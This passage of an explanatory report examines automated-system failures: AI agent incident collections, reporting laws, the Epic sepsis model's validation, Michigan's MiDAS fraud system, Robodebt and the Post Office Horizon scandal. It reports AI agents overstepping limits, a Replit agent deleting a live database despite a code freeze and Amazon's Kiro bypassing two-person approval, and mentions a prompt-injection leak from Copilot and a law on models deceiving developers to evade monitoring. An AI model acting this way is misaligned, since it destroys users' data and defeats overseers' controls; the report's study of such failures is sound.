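All 12 modes appeared at both levels, though often in different forms. At low autonomy, unnoticed errors were usually in something a person would read, such as the A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, which contained invented references. At high autonomy, errors could go straight into use. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in everyone else. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

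The finding that highly autonomous agents need no categories of their own is weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues developed the categories on mostly low-autonomy incidents and revised them until the incidents fitted. They acknowledge that a set with more autonomous agents might have led to different categories. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so comparing them with the low-autonomy ones partly compares newer products with older ones.

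Incidents in which someone saw a problem too late to stop it had the largest share of high-autonomy cases, at 54 of 60. Wang and colleagues decline to infer anything about frequency from this, but it is what one would expect if agents take many steps between human checks. A coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's main database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

### The Replit deletion and the settings behind it

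In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted a user's live production database. The user, a company founder, had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any.

The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still run destructive commands on the live system, so the company's data was safe only if the model followed the instruction. The same mistake could have done less harm in a different set-up. If the model could only suggest commands, the founder could have rejected this one before it ran. If the model's account had lacked permission to delete, the command would have failed. If the model had been working on a copy of the database, the original would have survived.

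Wang and colleagues therefore argue that what a person can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends more on the deployment settings than on the model. They also warn against trusting an approval step too much. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes, and took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

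The argument is convincing for Replit, but incident records are a poor way to test it. Neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database records how autonomous an agent was, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could reverse the result. A proper test would give one model the same task under several settings, as Wang and colleagues propose for future evaluations. If the argument is right, a developer's tests of a model are not enough to show that a particular deployment works. Whoever chose the permissions would also have to show that someone could catch or reverse a wrong command.

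### Two other collections of agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by mechanism, such as what triggered the agent and which tools it could use, and separates actual harm from demonstrations. The Replit deletion counts as harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which counts as a demonstration because no customer harm was documented.

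Of the registry's 487 records, 184 (38%) involved harm. That share mostly reflects how many researchers' findings went into the registry, so it is of very little use for estimating the risk of using an agent. Only 5 of the 285 disclosures of security flaws and research demonstrations involved harm, compared with 179 of the other 202 records, which are attacks or attempts in the wild and failures without an attacker. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved harm, or 31% without the 75 that came from a single website.

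The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a security benchmark whose 1,054 cases all depend on an attacker. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete a database when no one is attacking it.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from inside organisations, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. They sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes by the component that failed. In about half of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing its automatic health checks. These failures took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. At one company, an update to a search index led the system to write fluent answers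 from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Journalists would rarely hear of failures like this, so the public collections probably miss most of them.

### What a count of incidents can prove

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, and a good record also shows how. After Replit, no developer of coding agents can reasonably claim that a deleted database was unforeseeable. How often it happens is another matter, because the number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

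$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{uses} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures recorded}$$

Incident databases count failures but not how often each agent is used, so they can't establish a failure rate. Suppose they record 30 deletions by agent A, which has done 30 million tasks, and 3 by agent B, which has done 300,000. The recorded rate is one in a million for A and one in 100,000 for B. Assuming that the press covers both equally well, A has a tenth of B's failure rate despite having ten times as many recorded incidents. Driverless cars are easier to judge because companies count the miles. Even when the number of uses is known, the incident count gives only a lower bound on the failure rate if some failures go unrecorded.

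*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the database when it held just over 750 incidents. By June 2026 it held about twice as many. AI systems may have become less reliable in that time, but people also used them much more, and reporters and editors may have paid more attention. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates. They expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and say that missing records do not show that no incidents occurred.

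Combining the collections does not remove the dependence on the press. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) assembles 9,705 articles from the MIT, OECD and AIAAIC collections, and all of them are media reports. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides such reports into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of the coverage. That is a sensible way to track media attention, but it does not measure trends in harm.

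Checks by Wang and colleagues suggest that the public record is patchy. They compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title, and found only six in both. Someone who searched only the AI Incident Database would have missed 14 of the 30 different events. The sample is tiny, but the main search also found little overlap, with only 29 duplicates among 979 records.

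Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same calculation here gives 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 events. The method assumes that the samples are independent, but both collections rely on news coverage, so an event that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both. The real total could therefore be far higher.

To check their search, the researchers also read a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked out, and found 23 agent incidents. At that rate, the search missed about 230, roughly a quarter of all the agent incidents in the two collections. All 23 fit the existing list of 12 failure modes, which is some evidence that the list covers what the press reports. Careless screening is unlikely to explain the missed incidents, because two researchers who separately judged 50 candidates agreed closely (Cohen's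 kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, since companies know about failures that newspapers never report. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main rules. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident" involving a system that the Act classes as high-risk. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, to report a "critical safety incident".

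| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

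The European definition requires actual harm, so a near miss does not trigger a report. SB 53 mostly does the same. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but only if someone dies or is injured, so stealing a frontier model's weights is not in itself a critical safety incident. The exception is that, even without injury, developers must report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

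The Replit deletion would probably fall outside both laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the agent was not evading a frontier developer's monitoring. The lost data might count as serious harm to property in Europe, but a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. Small harms to many people can also go unreported, because no single one is serious enough. Some researchers at CSET therefore want companies to report every incident and near miss. Regulators would have many more reports to read, but they would also get a much better view of emerging problems.

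Companies also can't report failures they haven't noticed, so the silent failures Paul and Nandy describe could continue for days under any of these rules. Even complete reporting would not produce a failure rate. Sidhu and colleagues list what the European, OECD and CSET reporting frameworks have in common: a timeline, the system involved, the cause and the impact. The list does not include the number of times people used the system without incident, which is needed to calculate a rate, so a regulator would have to ask for it separately.

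## The Epic sepsis model in American hospitals

Hospitals can often supply the failure rates that incident databases can't, because they record every score a model gives and what happens to the patient afterwards. A well-studied example is a model developed by Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's electronic health records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call its sepsis model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

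Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which gives each piece of patient data a weight and combines the results into a risk score. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company studied hundreds of possible variables and settled on 50. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes and alerted staff when it passed a threshold the hospital had set.

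Hundreds of hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, about one in three patients who die in hospital have it, and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they deal with it. The model was also easy to switch on because it came with software the hospitals already had. The ACSH commentary *A.I. Systems Diagnosing Sepsis* quotes a passage that attributes the adoption to this convenience and to "loose federal regulations".

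### The Michigan study of 2021

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. *External validation* means testing a model on data from places or people other than those used to build it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

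The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis. Its positive predictive value was therefore 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

The model looks even worse when compared with doctors. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged. Of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Doctors therefore caught about 1,000 patients whom the model had missed.

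In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the missed cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from how each side defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had already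 acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But it didn't measure what hospitals mainly want from a sepsis alarm, which is to catch patients nobody has noticed yet.

### How version 1 picked up doctors' suspicions

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order makes the score jump at 12:15, which triggers an alert. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00, a test on past records will count this as almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor acted before the alert.

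The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives results from a study of the Epic model in 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. When the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.53, close to guessing, when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a test that doctors order once they suspect an infection. As with the 1997 pneumonia model, the data reflected what doctors did as well as how ill the patients were. An AUROC for a sepsis alarm therefore means little unless one knows which scores were used, since all three figures describe the same model at the same hospital.

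Hospitals continued to adopt version 1 after the 2021 study. Harris Health, a county system in Houston, began using it in December 2022. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency department visits there in 2023. When an alert counted only if sepsis followed within six hours, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%. Counting alerts at any point in the stay raised those figures to about 41% and 31%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after it had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

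Performance also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. These hospitals probably have the greatest need for accurate sepsis alerts.

### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use, adopted a more common definition of sepsis onset, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. These changes closely match the criticisms. But in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), Epic says it began the work in February 2021, four months before the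 Michigan study came out, so the study may have shaped the new version without prompting it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. They used the scores the model produced immediately after each health system switched it on. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and worsening organ function. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

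| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
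| Median warning, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three of its own sites. Michigan's result was slightly below that range and two of the others were above it, so this time the developer's claim was largely confirmed. Version 2 also beat version 1 at every site, where the old model's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It depended much less on what doctors had already done. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. However, all four health systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so the study can't show how well version 2 works without tuning.

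Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the Boston area. They also concluded that it performed well before doctors acted, though their results were somewhat mixed. The AUROC did not fall when they cut off the data at the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the data at the first order for a lactic acid test.

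A good AUROC did not produce a good PPV. At Michigan, 10,000 visits would include 410 cases of sepsis, of which the model would catch 60%, or 246. It would also wrongly flag 17% of the other 9,590 visits, or about 1,630, which gives a PPV of 13%. About seven of every eight flagged patients would not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common there. Michigan's 13% is also hardly better than the 12% that version 1 managed in 2021, even though version 2 caught nearly twice the share of cases at the same specificity. The sepsis rate was about 7% in the earlier study and 4.1% in the later one, which cancelled most of the gain. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough.)

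The thresholds are the best argument for *local validation*, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients, because neither Michigan nor Emory could have determined the right threshold from the model alone. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also have raised many more false alarms.

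The exclusions also make the 60% sensitivity less impressive. Epic advises hospitals to disregard a patient's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model flagged only about 42% of all the cases there in advance. At Emory the figure was about 54%. This calculation is a little harsh on Epic, since many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors didn't need an alarm, but it shows that a hospital would get advance warnings for fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients.

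Even the AUROC depends on how researchers define sepsis and which patients they include. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 visits and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The choice of patients mattered even more. About 68% of the visits were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and giving most of those patients a low score is fairly easy. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all visits.

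### Counting alerts instead of patients

The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan received 93 predictions, but the main results for version 2 treat each hospital visit as a single prediction. If the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, the visit counts as a success, even if the alert came days too early to be useful.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also took each prediction separately and checked whether sepsis followed within a fixed time. With a limit of four hours, the PPV fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have to assess 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. With a limit of 12 hours, they would have to assess 21 to 35. If sepsis at any later point in the stay counted, they would have to assess only 4 to 8.

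*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger difference at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The study used version 2 without local training, and staff did not see its scores. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5% when counted by patient, but 0.62 and about 4% when counted by prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

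They argue that counting by patient makes the model look better than it is. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of less than five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. For patients who developed sepsis, the method covered only the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms.

Other hospitals may not see a drop as large as the one at Tufts. With a locally trained model, Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 when they scored individual predictions over eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so giving higher scores to new arrivals, who are at greater risk, does not raise the model's AUROC.

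The better way of counting depends on how a hospital uses the alerts. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list, counting by patient is reasonable. If every alert interrupts a nurse, counting by prediction is closer to what the nurse experiences, and a PPV of 4% is a good reason to stop reading the alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

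Hospitals often respond by muting repeat alerts for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, having found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making them more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms often silenced later alerts just before sepsis began. If that is right, a setting that hospital staff choose for good reasons can remove nearly all the model's value.

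### Whether patients do better

An accurate warning helps a patient only if someone acts on it and would otherwise have acted later or not at all. None of the accuracy studies measured this. Dutta and colleagues cite just one study that suggests Epic's model improved outcomes. It found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began than before. They point out that the study used billing codes to identify patients, and that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe cases and 20 of those patients die. If it then also detects 50 mild cases and all of those patients survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though nobody has received better treatment.

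Better evidence comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth. The hospital reports that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see Epic's alerts, and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. Because patients were randomised, a change in the mix of patients is unlikely to explain the result. But the trial took place in one emergency department, and the alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so how the hospital organised its response may have mattered as much as the model.

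The trial came out before version 2, so version 1 may have helped patients at a hospital that prepared its staff to respond, even though it was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't. Version 2 is much better at this, but no one yet knows whether it saves lives.

### Who supplied the evidence

Hospital researchers produced most of the public evidence on both versions, and it came late. The Michigan study appeared about three years after version 1, and the study of four health systems appeared more than three years after version 2. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

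The University of Michigan used version 1 to trigger alerts until it switched to version 2 in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their results. Wong, Currey and colleagues explain that they could not run both versions silently for a fairer comparison, because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that has built its routines around an alarm may keep using it even after it is shown to perform poorly, especially if there is no replacement.

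Mass General Brigham tested version 2 of the model before deciding whether to show its scores to anyone. It trained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits, then ran it silently on the 198,494 visits in the study. Few small hospitals could do the same. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in more than five months, which is not many for choosing a threshold.

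Outsiders can't easily check Epic's own tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic staff as the source for the company's AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88 and say that Epic's customers can get full details of how it developed the model. The difference is small, but a patient or an independent researcher has no obvious way to find out which range is right.

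Federal rules did little to produce evidence earlier. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis for the advice themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. A proprietary score based on dozens of variables probably does not meet this condition. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA listed software that raises an alarm about sepsis as an example of a device it regulates. FDA guidance is not binding, however, and Harris Health switched on version 1 less than three months later. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its policy on some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation. It has authorised at least one sepsis tool from another developer, so it can review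 such models before sale.

The other federal rule required disclosure. Hospitals need certified records software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that from January 2025, developers of certified software with a predictive tool had to manage the tool's risks and give its users 31 facts about it, including which patients it was meant for, how its developer had validated it and how well it performed. In the terms of *Schaffer*, this was close to a burden of production without a burden of persuasion, since the developer had to hand over its evidence but did not have to reach any particular level of accuracy. The requirement began about seven years after Epic released version 1.

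ONC is now withdrawing these requirements through a new rule, HTI-5, which became final on 26 October 2026. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revises seven others, and ends the duties to disclose the 31 facts and to manage risks. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as much milder than the proposal of December 2025, although the final rule still removes the AI disclosures. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the expected saving at $1.55 billion for the whole rule, of which the AI provisions are only one part. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027.

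ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that lighter rules will give developers more time to meet hospitals' needs and attract more competitors, giving hospitals more choice. That may well happen, and the old disclosures did cost money to produce. But a hospital needs to know how two sepsis alarms perform to choose sensibly between them, and a developer with poor results now has less reason to reveal them. Large health systems can demand the figures in their contracts or run a silent test, as Mass General Brigham did. A small rural hospital probably can't do either, so it will depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

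## Accusations made by computer in Michigan and at the British Post Office

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer decide who had committed fraud, and the people accused had to show that the computer was wrong. No one had to check its findings first, whereas a nurse who gets a sepsis alarm checks the patient. The British Post Office similarly took the people who ran its branches to court over shortfalls that appeared in its faulty accounting software.

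### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Government Technology reports. It mostly applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. One of the fullest public descriptions is in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court's ruling in a suit against the system's contractors and some agency officials. The court had to take the claimants' account as true at that stage, though the state's own reviews later supported much of it. The process went roughly like this:

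1. MiDAS compared what a claimant had reported with records from employers and other agencies.
2. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. This asked whether they had intentionally given false information, and offered multiple-choice reasons, but did not explain what had raised the suspicion.
3. The claimant had 10 days to answer. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, or to old addresses.
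4. If no answer came in time, MiDAS made a finding of fraud by default. Certain answers led to the same finding automatically.
5. The claimant then owed the benefits, a penalty and interest. They had 30 days to appeal, after which the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The statute set the penalty at 400%, so the agency could not lower it by itself (Associated Press, 2017). Someone with $2,000 in disputed benefits would therefore owe $10,000 before interest.

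Failing to respond to a fraud accusation is poor evidence of guilt when the accused person may not know about it. Michigan's MiDAS system reviewed old cases, some from 2007, and a person who had found a job years earlier had little reason to keep checking an unemployment account. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a finding by the state auditor that the agency's notices in 2014 were inadequate, so the accused could not appeal in time. Only 8% of the fraud findings that people did appeal were upheld.

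Many of the mismatches came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for eight weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other five. Her employer reports $5,200, which averages $400 a week. She appears to have earned $400 in each of the five weeks for which she truthfully reported no earnings.

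### What the state found when it checked

The first review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. Associated Press (2017) put the error rate at 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had called for a review of every case decided by computer. The agency later extended its review to all of those cases and to cases in which staff had played some part, and finished in August 2017.

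| Cases reviewed | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review: decided by computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final result: decided by computer alone | about 40,000 | 85% |
| Final result: begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Final result: all cases | over 62,000 | about 70% |

The final figures, including a total of 43,928 reversals, come from MIRS News Service. The number decided by computer alone is derived from the other totals by subtraction. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

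WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) explains that the review covered people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The system treated the lack of an appeal as settling the matter, yet the state could not defend its own finding in about seven out of ten of these cases.

But a reversal does not prove that the person was innocent. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 of the cases in which staff had been involved. The agency had overturned 6,872 of them, and 72% of those reversals involved averaged wages. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed averaging as proof that someone worked in a particular week, so the agency reversed the finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often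 didn't. Some of these people may therefore have been working. Missing weekly records, which had counted against the claimant under MiDAS, counted against the state in the review.

The 44% figure is also a reason for caution about human review, because a person who checks a computer's finding by the same faulty rule will tend to agree with it. Investigators presumably caught some mistakes, but they may also have received different kinds of cases, so it is unclear how much their review contributed to the gap between 85% and 44%.

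### Getting damages took eight years

In August 2015, the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. An agreement in a federal lawsuit later made this change binding, which protected future claimants (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The main case about compensation was *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that Grant Bauserman filed in September 2015. He and two other claimants argued that the agency had taken their property without due process, the fair procedure that Michigan's constitution guarantees.

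The state first argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling that let the suit proceed only for people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, exactly six months before Bauserman filed. The system had been running for well over a year by that date, and people who had lost money earlier could not join.

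The state then argued that it did not owe damages. Michigan Public (2022) reports that the state had repaid the money it took, but resisted paying for the harm caused by taking it. One man it had accused, for example, had worked 12-hour overtime days once the deductions began. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, and the parties settled for $20 million three months later. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that a court approved the settlement in January 2024.

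About 3,000 people shared the settlement, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Michigan Public estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, so fewer than one in twelve received damages. Claimants had to notice that the state was collecting money from them, find a lawyer and meet the deadline, and the state lost nothing by waiting.

Australia made the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, began in 2015 and expanded the next year. The government took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although welfare payments depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. It then asked recipients to explain any difference from what they had reported, which could mean finding payslips from years before. If they didn't, it often treated the average as their actual income and raised a debt. In 2019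 the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt based on averaging alone. The judge who approved a later settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Horizon and the presumption about computers

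The Post Office's Horizon system was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Supplied by Fujitsu, it recorded sales and payments in each branch and calculated how much cash should be there. It matters here because, under English law, courts presume that a computer of any kind was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon reported. Many paid out of their savings. Others were charged with theft, fraud or false accounting. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in a single Act.

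English law had once put the burden on the party relying on a computer record. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept the record out of a criminal trial unless that party showed both that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate and that the computer had been operating properly, or at least that any fault had not affected the record. Prosecutors often met this requirement with a certificate.

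In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reform, recommended repealing section 69. It thought the section was a serious burden for records from large networks, where one witness could hardly vouch for every machine, and that it missed the most common cause of error, people entering the wrong data. It also accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from bad input. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the courts fell back on an older presumption about mechanical instruments, which they had applied to things like traffic lights. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the current rule to the 1999 Act.

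The Law Commission had a reasonable concern that courts would waste a lot of time if someone had to prove that every till and telephone exchange was in order. The presumption is also fairly easy to rebut in theory, because a defendant needs only some evidence of a fault, and then the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults in Horizon. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which sub-postmasters obtained only in the civil litigation that led to the 2019 ruling. A sub-postmaster could see that the cash did not match the screen, but a theft would produce the same mismatch. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly sought data about Horizon for her defence and received little. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021.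 It found that the Post Office had effectively tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the system as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove that there had been no loss.

Sub-postmasters could also bear the burden of proof in civil cases. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 in 2007 and represented himself. The judge held that he had to show the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost and had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000. Because the Post Office did not carry the burden, it had an incentive not to look for the bugs, much as Hay and Spier's model would suggest.

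The presumption also has a statistical weakness, because disputes are not a random sample of a computer's output. A computer that is almost always right can still be wrong in many of the disputed cases. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, that the software gets 99.95% of the 120,000 yearly results right, and that 60 managers a year steal. The software will produce 60 false shortfalls a year, so a shortfall is as likely to come from a bug as from a theft.

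### The 2025 call for evidence

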